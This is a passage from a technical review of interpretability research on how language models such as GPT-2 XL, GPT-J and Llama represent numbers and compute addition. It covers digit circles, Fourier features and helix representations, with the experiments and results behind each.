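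They also trained probes for other remainders, from mod 2 to mod 25. The probes for mod 2, 4, 5, 10 and 20 tied for the highest score on new numbers. This fits the base 5 result, since the probes for mod 2 and mod 5 also did well, and remainders mod 4 and mod 20 depend on the tens digit as well as the units digit. The probe for mod 10 transferred best to words. Levy and Geva point out that this earlier study did not look for the tens or hundreds digits.

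### How well digit circles predict size

Could the digit circles explain why linear magnitude probes succeed? A single circle per digit is not enough. The digits from 0 to 9 have a variance of 8.25. The best estimate of a digit d from a weighted sum of its cosine and sine, plus a constant, is

4.5 − cos(36° × d) − 3.08 sin(36° × d)

This estimate accounts for 5.24 of the variance, which gives

R² = 5.24/8.25 ≈ 0.63

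The largest errors occur at 0 and 9, which are neighbours on the circle. The formula estimates them as 3.5 and 5.5.

Combining the three digits does not help, because the digits vary independently from 0 to 999 and the circle for the tens contains no information about the hundreds. Predicting the full number from a weighted sum of all three circles therefore gives the same R² of about 0.63, with a typical error of 174. On the same range, the linear probes that Wallace and colleagues trained on word embeddings had typical errors of 21.5 to 64.4. Zhu and colleagues reported a much higher R² for LLaMA-2 and Mistral, though on a logarithmic scale and over a wider range.

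Better linear probes must therefore use something beyond a single circle per digit, perhaps a separate direction for magnitude or additional patterns for each digit. If the hidden state contained every wave that fits a whole number of times into ten steps, with periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2, a weighted sum of these waves could recover each digit exactly.

### Turning 375 into 325

Levy and Geva tested whether Llama 3 8B uses the circles by giving it prompts such as "375 + 0 =", which it normally completes with 375, and rotating one digit's circle by half a turn at layer 3. Rotating the circle for the tens digit should change the answer to 325.

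If c is the part of the hidden state h along the two directions of the digit's probe, a simple reversal would give h − 2c. Levy and Geva removed c and added back 19 times its reverse:

new h = h − c − 19c

They searched for the largest factor at which the model still answered with a number. They made the edit this strong because they thought the model might have several representations of the same number, in which case a larger value could give the edited one more weight.

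They flipped each digit of every number from 0 to 999. An answer counted as exact only if the edited digit changed by 5 and the others stayed the same. It counted as close if it differed from the intended number by at most about one unit in the edited digit's place.

| Digit flipped | Exact | Close |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% |
| Units | 15% | 50% |

By comparison, the linear edit towards a chosen number was exact in less than 1 percent of cases, and a random replacement would be exact in 0.1 percent. The close results are harder to judge for the hundreds, because a miss of up to 100 in either direction counts as close and about one random number in five would meet that standard. For the tens, only about one in fifty would, so a rate of 50 percent is much stronger evidence.

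The experiment shows that the digit circles predictably influence Llama's answers. But 85 to 90 percent of the edits did not produce the intended number, even though the model only had to repeat its input. The test also does not show that Llama uses the circles to add, since adding 0 requires no arithmetic. The comparison with the linear edit is somewhat uneven, because Levy and Geva tuned the strength of the circular edit by search, whereas the target number determined the size of the linear edit.

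Levy and Geva suggest that some information may have moved to later tokens before layer 3, or that the hidden state contains several redundant representations at once, and they do not claim that the circles are the model's only number format. The base 5 result makes redundancy plausible, and redundancy could also explain some of the near misses. Adding 5 to a digit changes whether it is odd or even. If the model has a separate feature for odd and even numbers, the edit leaves that feature unchanged, so the circle could indicate a 2, for example, while the other feature still indicated an odd digit. The model might then answer with a 1 or a 3. Later work also found individual neurons that respond to only one digit position, which is another reason to think the model represents numbers by their digits.

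### Digit probes as error detectors

Digit probes can also decode an answer before the model writes it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) studies an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B, which uses one token per digit and therefore writes the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum first. The model got 3,329 of 319,972 sums below 1,000 wrong. All but one of these errors included a wrong hundreds digit, while only 16 percent included a wrong units digit.

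Sun and colleagues selected 800 sums, balanced between those Gemma got right and those it got wrong, and trained probes on its hidden state at the equals sign. In the last few layers, a circular probe predicted the hundreds digit that Gemma was about to write with about 92 percent accuracy. An MLP probe with 512 neurons did no better. A linear probe that estimated the digit as a plain quantity did poorly in every layer, as one would expect if Gemma represents the digits on a circle.

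Sun and colleagues then trained probes to predict the correct digit instead of the digit Gemma produced. These probes also exceeded 90 percent accuracy, even though many of Gemma's answers in the sample were wrong. The probes do not seem to be simply reading the two input numbers and adding them, because MLP probes could already read the digits of both inputs with 88 to 100 percent accuracy at layer 5, while the correct result became readable only much later. The researchers conclude that the hidden state probably contains partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes refine and the model does not always use.

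If one probe predicts Gemma's answer and another the correct one, a disagreement between them signals a mistake. Detectors built this way, or trained directly to recognise mistakes, were right more than 90 percent of the time. Without further training, they were right about 85 percent of the time on individual steps of word problems. When a detector flagged a step, Sun and colleagues added a short message such as "That step looks suspicious" and let Gemma recalculate it. The best messages corrected 21 of the 178 mistakes the detector had caught (11.8 percent) and introduced no errors into the 22 correct steps it had flagged by accident.

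In ordinary use, false alarms would be much more common, because the test data contained far more mistakes than Gemma normally makes. Gemma gets 98.6 percent of simple three-digit sums right, so a detector that correctly classified 95 percent of both right and wrong answers would raise nearly four false alarms for every mistake it caught.

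## Fourier analysis of small networks and of GPT-2 XL

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a Fourier transform instead of probes to work out how a small network adds. The network did addition mod 113, where sums wrap around to 0 at 113, so 100 + 50 = 37. It was a transformer, like today's language models, but with only one layer, 128 values per hidden state and 512 neurons. Each number from 0 to 112 had its own token, and the input was two of these tokens followed by an equals sign.

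Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but still failed on the rest. It got those right only after around 10,000 passes through the data, a delayed jump in accuracy that researchers call grokking.

The network's input did not indicate the order of the numbers. Yet when Nanda and colleagues applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of 0 to 112, arranged in order, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had notable strength, and later parts of the network used just five. A wave of frequency k completes k turns over the 113 numbers, so its period is 113/k. The five frequencies were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, with periods between 2.2 and 8.1. These values have no special meaning, and four more networks with different random starting weights each ended up with its own set of three or four.

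### How the Clock algorithm adds

Suppose a and b sit at the angles α and β on a circle. The network stores their cosines and sines and needs those of α + β. The point at α is (cos α, sin α), and the point a quarter turn further on is (−sin α, cos α). Rotating the first point by β mixes the two in the proportions cos β and sin β:

(cos(α + β), sin(α + β)) = cos β × (cos α, sin α) + sin β × (−sin α, cos α)

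Written out separately, the two coordinates are the angle-addition identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

The network must then choose an answer. It gives each candidate c, at the angle γ, the score

cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum. For any given candidate, cos γ and sin γ are constants, so the score is a weighted sum that the output weights can compute. The only difficult part is multiplying the values for a by the values for b.

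To add 7 and 6 on a ten-step circle, start with 7 at 252°, or (−0.31, −0.95), and 6 at 216°, or (−0.81, −0.59). The identities give

cosine: (−0.31)(−0.81) − (−0.95)(−0.59) = 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31

sine: (−0.95)(−0.81) + (−0.31)(−0.59) = 0.77 + 0.18 = 0.95

The point (−0.31, 0.95) is at 108°, the position of 3. The candidate 3 therefore scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.81, and 8, on the opposite side of the circle, scores −1. The circle gives the units digit of 13 but not the tens digit.

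With 113 steps, the margin on a single circle is much smaller. On the circle with frequency 14, a candidate 8 away from the correct sum scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. On the circle with frequency 35, the same candidate scores −0.990. The network uses several circles because combining their scores widens the margin. If all five circles count equally, the correct sum has a total of 5 and the candidate 8 away has about 1.4.

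### Evidence that the network works this way

Nanda and colleagues found the identities in the network itself. The weights that turn neuron outputs into scores use almost exactly ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Along the direction for the cosine of frequency 14, the neurons' combined output was mainly

44.6 cos α cos β − 43.6 sin α sin β

which is close to 44 times cos(α + β). In all ten directions, a single cosine or sine of α + β explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variance.

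Attention computes some of the products. An attention head multiplies the values it copies from a token by the weight it gives that token. In two of the network's four heads, both factors follow waves of the same frequency, so the result contains products such as cos α cos β. The MLP computes more products, and in 433 of its 512 neurons, products and squares of waves with a single frequency account for over 85 percent of the variance.

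The ablations supported this account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores increased the network's loss, the measure of error that training minimises, while removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70 percent. When Nanda and colleagues erased the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 that would result from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

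They also ran such ablations on earlier stages of training. A version of the network restricted to the five frequencies began to improve on new pairs well before the full network did. The circles had therefore been developing for thousands of passes, while errors from memorised answers hid their effect.

Nanda said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that finding the algorithm took a week and a half of staring at the weights, and that it was not at all obvious beforehand. Nanda later commented, in a review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, an earlier write-up of the work, that people often overrate it and that a small model and a clean task had made interpretation unusually easy.

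### The Pizza algorithm

A network can use the same circles without adding angles. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer networks on addition mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention gave every token the same weight and so could not multiply. Both learned to add and arranged their number embeddings in circles. The network with ordinary attention used the Clock algorithm, while the one with constant attention used a method that Zhong and colleagues call Pizza.

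Pizza starts with the midpoint of the two numbers. On a ten-step circle, the midpoint of 7 and 6 is at 234°, halfway between 252° and 216°. The midpoint of 8 and 5, which have the same sum, is also at 234°, but closer to the centre. The midpoint of 1 and 2 is at 54°, on the same line through the centre but on the other side. In general, the midpoint is

cos((α − β)/2) × (cos((α + β)/2), sin((α + β)/2))

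All pairs whose sum ends in 3 therefore have midpoints on one line, and each of the other units digits has its own line. These lines divide the disc like the cuts in a pizza.

To get from the line to the answer, the network has to double the angle. Twice 234° is 468°, which is equivalent to 108°, the position of 3. The network can do this without multiplication because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly equal to cos 2t, and two simple neurons can compute an absolute value. For 7 + 6, this approximation gives the point (−0.21, 0.79), at 105°, which is still closest to the position of 3.

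The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 4 and 9, like that of 0 and 5, is the centre, which lies on all ten lines. More circles help because numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network solved 32.8 percent of the sums with one circle and all of them with six. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to solve them all.

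The two algorithms also produce different scores. In the Clock algorithm, the correct answer's score doesn't depend on how far apart a and b are. In Pizza, the score is also multiplied by |cos((α − β)/2)|, which shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. The constant-attention network's scores followed the Pizza pattern. For each of its three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variance in the scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75 percent.

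At 75 percent, the wrong formula still fits fairly well. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports a similar overlap for addition mod 31, where the waves of the Clock algorithm explained 81 percent of the variance in artificial Pizza scores. A good fit to cosines of α + β − γ is therefore weak evidence for the Clock algorithm unless researchers also test how the scores depend on the distance between a and b.

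Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes. Networks with weak attention tended to learn the Pizza algorithm, and those with strong attention the Clock algorithm. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they learned Clock instead of Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that one network can contain both. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes another variant, in which two-layer networks compute the answer by a kind of majority vote among waves.

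Small transformers do not always arrange numbers in a circle either. By a strict criterion, only 34 percent of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve.

Finding circles in a language model's representations therefore does not show how the model adds. When Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed that pretrained models use the Clock algorithm, they needed evidence of how the models compute sums as well as how they represent numbers.

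### Ordinary addition in GPT-2 XL

Circles suit addition mod 113 because it wraps around by definition. It was not obvious that a language model would also use them for ordinary addition, which does not wrap around. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) noticed that most of the models' wrong answers on sums of two numbers up to 260 were off by a multiple of 10, which was a sign of circles.

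| Model | Errors that are multiples of 10 |
|---|---|
| GPT-J | 93% |
| Phi-2 | 73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 100% |
| PaLM-2 | 87% |

If errors of all sizes were equally common, the share would be about 10 percent, so the models evidently computed the units digit more reliably than the rest of the answer. This pattern is compatible with either separate digits or waves, as are the errors that Levy and Geva found in longer sums.

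Zhou and colleagues studied the internals of GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. It has a single token for every number from 0 to 520, so they limited the two numbers in each addition to at most 260. They fine-tuned the model (continued its training) on 27,400 addition questions in five wordings. It then answered 99.74 percent of 3,420 new questions correctly.

The logit lens tracks the calculation by applying the model's final scoring step to hidden states from earlier layers, which shows what answer the model would give if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30, this answer was seldom exactly right but often within 10 of the correct sum. The model therefore reaches a rough estimate and then refines it, rather than retrieving a memorised answer in one step.

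The same technique also shows how much each attention or MLP component contributes to the score of every number. For the prompt "Put together 15 and 93. Answer:", Zhou and colleagues found that most MLP components favoured numbers near 108. Other components favoured all numbers with the same remainder as 108 for some modulus, regardless of size. The MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of even numbers, and the attention component in layer 40 favoured numbers with the same remainder as 108 mod 5 and mod 10. Almost all attention components had such a repeating pattern.

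Zhou and colleagues then applied a Fourier transform to the scores for the numbers 0 to 520. Over the whole test set, the most prominent short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave of period 2.5 repeats twice every five numbers, so, like the wave of period 5, its value depends only on a number's remainder mod 5. The MLP components also had strong waves with long periods, but the attention components did not.

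Zhou and colleagues added up only the five strongest waves in the final scores for 15 + 93, and the total peaked at 108. A simplified version with five equally strong waves that all peak at 108 shows how this can work.

| Number | Period 2 | Period 2.5 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 520 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 4.99 |
| 107 | −1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
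| 108 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 109 | −1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.81 |
| 118 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 4.99 |
| 208 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 | 4.35 |

The short waves easily rule out 107 and 109, but they cannot distinguish 108 from 98 or 118. Only the long wave can, and its margin here is just 0.01, so a small disturbance would make the answer wrong by exactly 10. This would explain the models' typical mistakes. A real model can widen the margin with stronger long waves.

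However, the long wave only needs to peak within 5 of the correct answer. If its peak is anywhere between 103 and 113, 108 is still the nearest number that ends in 8. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the long wave, of period 520, in the output of every component, GPT-2 XL got about 96.5 percent of the sums wrong, with answers spread in a bell curve around the correct one. When they kept only the wave of period 2, the answers were correctly even or odd 99.59 percent of the time.

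### Filtering out short or long waves

Zhou and colleagues next removed whole groups of waves. Their filter replaces each component's output with the closest list of values that contributes nothing to the number scores at the chosen frequencies. They set the boundary between short and long periods at 10.4, so periods of 10, 5, 2.5 and 2 all count as short. The table gives GPT-2 XL's accuracy after they applied the filter in every layer.

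| Components filtered | Long waves removed | Short waves removed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.12% | 78.36% |
| MLP | 35.89% | 98.10% |
| Both | 5.94% | 27.08% |

Removing the long waves from the MLPs lowers accuracy from 99.74 to 35.89 percent, while removing them from the attention components has almost no effect. For short waves, attention matters more than the MLPs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the MLPs mainly estimate the size of the answer and that attention mainly determines its remainders.

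The split between attention and MLPs is not strict. Removing short waves from the attention components lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points and removing them from the MLPs lowers it by under 2, but removing them from both lowers it by 73. The MLPs must therefore be able to supply much of the remainder information when attention does not. For example, the MLP in layer 33 favours even numbers.

The types of mistakes are more informative than the accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues removed the long waves from the MLPs, the answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the units digit stayed correct. When they removed the short waves from attention, all errors were smaller than 6. General damage to the model would be unlikely to produce two such different patterns, so the experiment is good evidence that GPT-2 XL uses both kinds of wave.

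The filter removes only what a component contributes directly to the final scores. If an attention component passes on information about size in a form that a later MLP converts, the filter leaves that information in place. The 99.12 percent in the table therefore does not rule out a role for attention in estimating size. Attention must play some role, because without it no information about 15 or 93 could reach the token where the model produces its answer.

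### Where the waves come from

The number embeddings of GPT-2 XL contain these waves even before fine-tuning, as do those of RoBERTa and Phi-2. When GPT-J and Phi-2 add numbers without fine-tuning, using only four worked examples in the prompt, their later layers also have peaks at periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

To find out whether training on addition alone would produce the same waves, Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 XL from random weights on the addition questions. It reached 94.44 percent accuracy but had no prominent short waves in its embeddings or its scores. Every answer was within 2 of the correct one, and errors of 1 were frequent. One would expect such errors if the network represented numbers as noisy positions on a line, and they are the opposite of the errors that pretrained models make. A network can therefore add quite well in this range without periodic features.

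GPT-2 small, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters, did worse, getting only 53.95 percent of the sums right when trained from random weights. Zhou and colleagues then repeated the training with the pretrained model's number embeddings, which they kept fixed, and random weights everywhere else. Accuracy rose to 100 percent in all five runs, training took less time, and the short waves appeared in the outputs of most layers.

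The pretrained embeddings were enough to make up the difference. The experiment doesn't show that the waves in them were responsible, because the embeddings also contain information about size. In a plot of GPT-2's embeddings, the numbers clustered by magnitude as well as by whether they were multiples of 10. Removing only the short waves from the embeddings before training would have distinguished between the two explanations. Still, the network that received the embeddings went on to produce short waves, so it probably used the ones in the embeddings.

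### Choices behind a Fourier transform

Zhu and colleagues had to decide to look for a number's logarithm before they could train a probe, and Levy and Geva had to choose a base. A Fourier transform of the scores for 0 to 520 compares them with waves of 260 different periods at once, so nobody had to guess the periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 before finding them in GPT-2 XL. But the method still depends on two choices.

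The result of a Fourier analysis depends partly on the order in which the numbers are listed. In the network of Nanda and colleagues, the wave of frequency 14 has a period of about 8. If the tokens are listed as 0, 8, 16 and so on, wrapping around at 113, the same wave completes only one cycle over the whole list. If they are listed in random order, the wave is spread over all frequencies and leaves no clear peak. Counting order is a natural choice for addition, but the right order may be unknown for other tasks or kinds of token.

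The other choice is to describe the pattern with sine waves. Suppose a neuron responds equally to all numbers that end in 8 and to no others. It doesn't represent numbers on a circle, yet its Fourier transform has peaks at periods 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. A spectrum like that of GPT-2 XL could therefore come partly from detectors for individual digits. Zhou and colleagues list no peak near 3⅓ for addition, which is evidence against detectors as the whole explanation, although a version of GPT-2 XL that they fine-tuned on multiplication did have one. Later work found that a peak in the spectrum does not guarantee that a probe can recover the remainder.

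The long waves are even harder to interpret. A component that grows steadily with the number, a circle of period 100 and a separate code for the tens digit all add strength at periods above 10.4, and the filter removes them together. The experiments show that GPT-2 XL depends on something that changes slowly from one number to the next, but not whether it is a line, a large circle or both.

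## The helix model of numbers in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark combined a line and circles in one formula and measured how much of a model's addition it explains. They tested three pretrained models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 percent right, GPT-J 80.5 percent and Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, because its MLPs are simpler than Llama's.

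### A line, a jump at 100 and three peaks

Before fitting a helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on the numbers 0 to 360 and collected the hidden states after the first layer, which they call layer 0. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction with most of the remaining variation, and so on. For 0 to 99, the position along the first direction rose almost linearly with the number. For 0 to 360, it jumped sharply at 100. GPT-J therefore seems to represent three-digit numbers differently, and they limited the two inputs in their addition problems to numbers below 100, although the sums go up to 198.

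The distance between the hidden states of two numbers varied with a clear period of 10. It also grew with the difference between the numbers, though more and more slowly. Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 alone could not produce this growth.

A Fourier transform of the 360 hidden states had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, along with many long periods. The peak at 2 disappeared when Kantamneni and Tegmark used 361 numbers, which do not contain a whole number of cycles of period 2. They call this sensitivity a limitation and the spectrum preliminary. *Convergent Evolution* shows that a peak at a period does not guarantee that a number's remainder modulo that period is readable, so the case for the helix depends on the experiments that followed.

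### The helix formula

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe each number a with nine values:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

For 37, these are

B(37) = [37, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.68, 0.73]

The model's hidden state for a is then approximately

h(a) = C × B(a)

where C is a matrix with nine columns. Each column is a direction in the hidden state, and B(a) gives the distance to move along each one. With one circle, the points for successive numbers wind around a straight axis and form an ordinary helix. Here four circles share one axis, which Kantamneni and Tegmark call a generalised helix. The sine of period 2 is zero at every integer, so only eight of the nine values do any work.

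Kantamneni and Tegmark took the periods 2, 5 and 10 from the spectrum. The period 100 was partly a choice, because long periods are hard to interpret in a spectrum. They picked it because it was strong and because people write numbers in base 10. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues later tried every period up to 150 on Llama 3.1 8B in *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026). They found clear signals at 2, 5, 10 and 20, but a diffuse one at longer periods.

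The formula predicts the hidden state from the number, the reverse of what a probe does, so researchers can use it to create an artificial state and insert it into the model. GPT-J reads from left to right, so its hidden state at the first number does not depend on the second. Each layer therefore has only 100 different states to fit. Kantamneni and Tegmark reduced these states to 100 principal components, fitted C by linear regression, and converted the result back to the full 4,096 values.

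The resulting directions were mostly at right angles to each other, except for those of the line and the sine of period 100. These two functions are also similar, so the regression can shift weight between them. This makes it hard to tell how much of GPT-J's representation of size lies on a line and how much on a large circle.

### Patching in the helix

To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the artificial states into other addition prompts and measured how much the logit of the matching sum rose. They compared the helix with several alternatives. The table gives the best layer for each.

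| State inserted at the first number | Rise in logit | Share of full effect |
|---|---|---|
| Full hidden state | 8.34 | 100% |
| Helix (line and four circles) | 7.21 | 86% |
| Four circles only | 6.83 | 82% |
| Nine principal components | 6.13 | 74% |
| Polynomial of degree 9 | 3.09 | 37% |

The nine principal components preserve more of the variation between hidden states than any other nine directions could. The helix preserves less but has a larger effect on the answer, so it must capture more of the variation that matters for addition.

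A polynomial of degree 9 can closely follow a straight line or a single slow wave, but not waves that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers. The polynomial's low score therefore suggests that more than half of the helix's effect depends on the short periods. A straight line is a special case of the polynomial, so a line alone would probably do no better than 3.09.

Adding the line to the four circles raises the score only from 6.83 to 7.21. In a blog post, Subhash Kantamneni says they included the line because it was unclear how a model could tell which of two numbers is larger from circles alone. The line may therefore matter more for comparison, which the paper does not test. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) describes a similar split in a small model that outputs the largest number so far in a sequence. The model uses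 one direction mainly to compare numbers and the rest of the representation to identify them.

A formula with nine adjustable directions might fit almost anything, so Kantamneni and Tegmark repeated the fit with the numbers in random order. The shuffled helix had no relevant effect on the answer. They also fitted the helix on 80 percent of the numbers and patched in its predictions for the other 20 percent, where it still outperformed the principal components. The results were similar for the second number in the sum, and for the first number in Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

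Removing the helix directions from GPT-J's hidden states damaged addition about as much as removing the whole hidden state, so the rest of the state has no intact copy of the number that GPT-J could use instead. This doesn't prove that the helix is the exact format, because the ablation also removes any other code that shares those directions, such as a circle for the units digit.

### Tasks the helix explains less well

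Kantamneni and Tegmark ran the same patching test on five other tasks.

| Task | Full state | Helix | Principal components | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| x − a = 0, find x | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 | 2.98 |

The helix works as well for subtraction as for addition, but it does worse than the principal components on division, multiplication and the equation. On division it only matches the polynomial, which suggests that its short waves contribute little there. The equation result is the most surprising, because the helix recovers just 68 percent of the full effect even though GPT-J only has to repeat the number a. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the hidden states contain structure that their formula leaves out.

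The result for multiplication fits the proof by Kreitner and colleagues that products have no simple rule on circles. A training experiment in *Manifold Pretraining Engineering* (Hong, Ma and Zhao, 2026) is also consistent with this proof. They fine-tuned an early version of OLMo-2-7B on a mixture of arithmetic tasks while pushing its number representations towards a helix. Accuracy was 13.0 percentage points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on addition and 18.9 points higher on subtraction, but 11.8 points lower on multiplication.

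### From 37 + 46 to 83

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds with the Clock algorithm, and they traced the calculation through the model's layers. For 37 + 46, the angles on two of the circles should be as follows.

| Circle | 37 | 46 | Sum of angles | Matching answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 | 252° | 216° | 468°, or 108° | 3, 13, … 83, … 193 |
| Period 100 | 133.2° | 165.6° | 298.8° | 83, 183 |

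The circle of period 10 gives the units digit, and the circle of period 100 narrows the answer to 83 or 183. Telling those two apart requires a component that keeps increasing past 100, such as the line.

Patching 20 of GPT-J's attention heads had about 84 percent of the effect of patching all 448. Eleven of the 20, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for 37 and 46 to the equals sign.

In layers 14 to 18, MLPs at the equals sign turn the two helices into a third, which represents 83. Four attention heads in layers 15 to 18 carry a mixture of all three helices and may help with this step. From layer 19 onwards, MLPs convert the helix for 83 into scores for possible answers, with help from the remaining five heads.

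Several measurements support this division of labour. A helix for the sum a + b has only nine values, but patching it in at the equals sign had more effect in some layers than patching in 27 principal components. The MLP outputs matched this helix increasingly well from layer 14 to layer 18. Kantamneni and Tegmark also used path patching, which changes a component's output along only one route through the network, to separate the component's direct effect on the scores from its effect through later components. The earlier MLPs acted mainly through later components, while those from layer 19 onwards had a larger direct effect.

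Kantamneni and Tegmark estimated each neuron's importance and kept the top 4,587, about 1 percent of the total. With every other neuron fixed at its average value, GPT-J still completed 80 percent of the prompts correctly. They then described the input to each of these neurons as a combination of linear and periodic terms in a, b and a + b, with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. Replacing the real inputs with these formulas preserved roughly 75 percent of the performance. The neurons had a similar split by layer. Those up to layer 18 depended mostly on the terms for a and b, and those in later layers depended mostly on the terms for a + b.

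Many of the later neurons raise and lower the scores of possible answers periodically as the answer increases. A period of 200 was unexpectedly common. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that this period may separate answers below 100 from those above, which would help the model choose between 83 and 183.

### The missing step

The experiments show that two helices enter layers 14 to 18 and a third comes out, but they don't show how the MLPs produce the third. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the network uses the angle-addition identities, but could not isolate this calculation.

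The evidence therefore does not fully distinguish the Clock algorithm from the Pizza algorithm, which also ends with a point at the angle of a + b. The helix for a + b has a single point for each sum, as in the Clock algorithm, and it fits well. But the Clock formula also fitted Pizza scores fairly well in the small networks of Zhong and colleagues, so a good fit alone does not rule out the Pizza algorithm.

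The evidence is weaker for Llama 3.1 8B. The helix worked well at the first number, but the helix for the sum fitted the hidden states at the equals sign considerably worse than in GPT-J or Pythia. Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses modified or additional algorithms. They suggest the reason may be its gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two weighted sums, but did not investigate further. Feucht and colleagues later identified 28 neurons that do much of Llama's addition on circles.

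Support for the representation itself is broader. In *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025), Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues used probes made of sine waves to read numbers accurately from most layers of six models. They consider this a confirmation and extension of the work on GPT-J.

### Why a line is not enough

Adding numbers on a line would be much simpler than adding angles on circles, so Kantamneni and Tegmark tested how well GPT-J could add with a line alone. They fitted a line to the numbers 0 to 99 using the first 50 principal components after layer 0, with an R² of 0.997. They then added the values the line gave for two numbers and checked whether the total was closest to the value for the correct sum. For sums below 100, this method gave the correct sum less than 20 percent of the time, whereas GPT-J itself got more than 80 percent right.

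Even with such a good fit, the remaining error is large enough to explain the poor addition. For the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 leaves a typical error of about 1.6. If the errors of the two inputs are independent, the sum is typically off by about 2.2. If the errors are also normally distributed, the sum falls within 0.5 of the correct answer about 18 percent of the time, close to the experimental result.

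The same line would give an estimate within 5 of the correct answer about 97 percent of the time, which is close enough to identify the answer once a circle has supplied the units digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark conjecture that models use circles to protect against noise, much as people add with decimal digits rather than a slide rule. They call the test preliminary. It measures the precision of one line after one layer, and GPT-J might have a more precise estimate of size elsewhere.

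### Errors of 10

A little more than half of GPT-J's wrong answers were numbers. Of these, 45.7 percent were exactly 10 too low and 27.9 percent were exactly 10 too high.

A missed carry would make an answer 10 too low, as when 37 + 46 comes out as 73. If missed carries caused these errors, the units digits of the two inputs should add up to 10 or more in nearly all of them, compared with 45 percent of all possible pairs. Kantamneni and Tegmark rejected this explanation because a carry was not significantly more common in these errors than in others.

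Kantamneni and Tegmark looked at how GPT-J converts the helix into scores. The strongest wave in the final scores usually had a period of 10, so 73 and 93 also score highly when the answer is 83. The scores also tended to fall slightly as the numbers rose, which could explain why answers were more often 10 too low than 10 too high, and why GPT-J made more mistakes when the inputs were large. This explanation fits the pattern well, but the researchers did not test it by changing the scores.

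### Digit circles and smooth waves

Levy and Geva describe a separate circle for each digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe waves that vary with the value of the whole number. The two accounts differ in how they represent the tens. As the number increases, the position on the tens circle changes only when the tens digit does, whereas a wave changes smoothly.

| Number | Tens-digit circle | Wave of period 100 |
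|---|---|---|
| 370 | 252° | 252° |
| 373 | 252° | 262.8° |
| 376 | 252° | 273.6° |
| 379 | 252° | 284.4° |
| 380 | 288° | 288° |

The difference matters for addition. On tens-digit circles, the angles for 37 and 46 add up to 252°, the angle for 7, and the model has to add another 36° for the carry to reach 8. A wave of period 100 needs no separate carry, so the absence of carry mistakes in GPT-J is mild evidence that it uses smooth waves.

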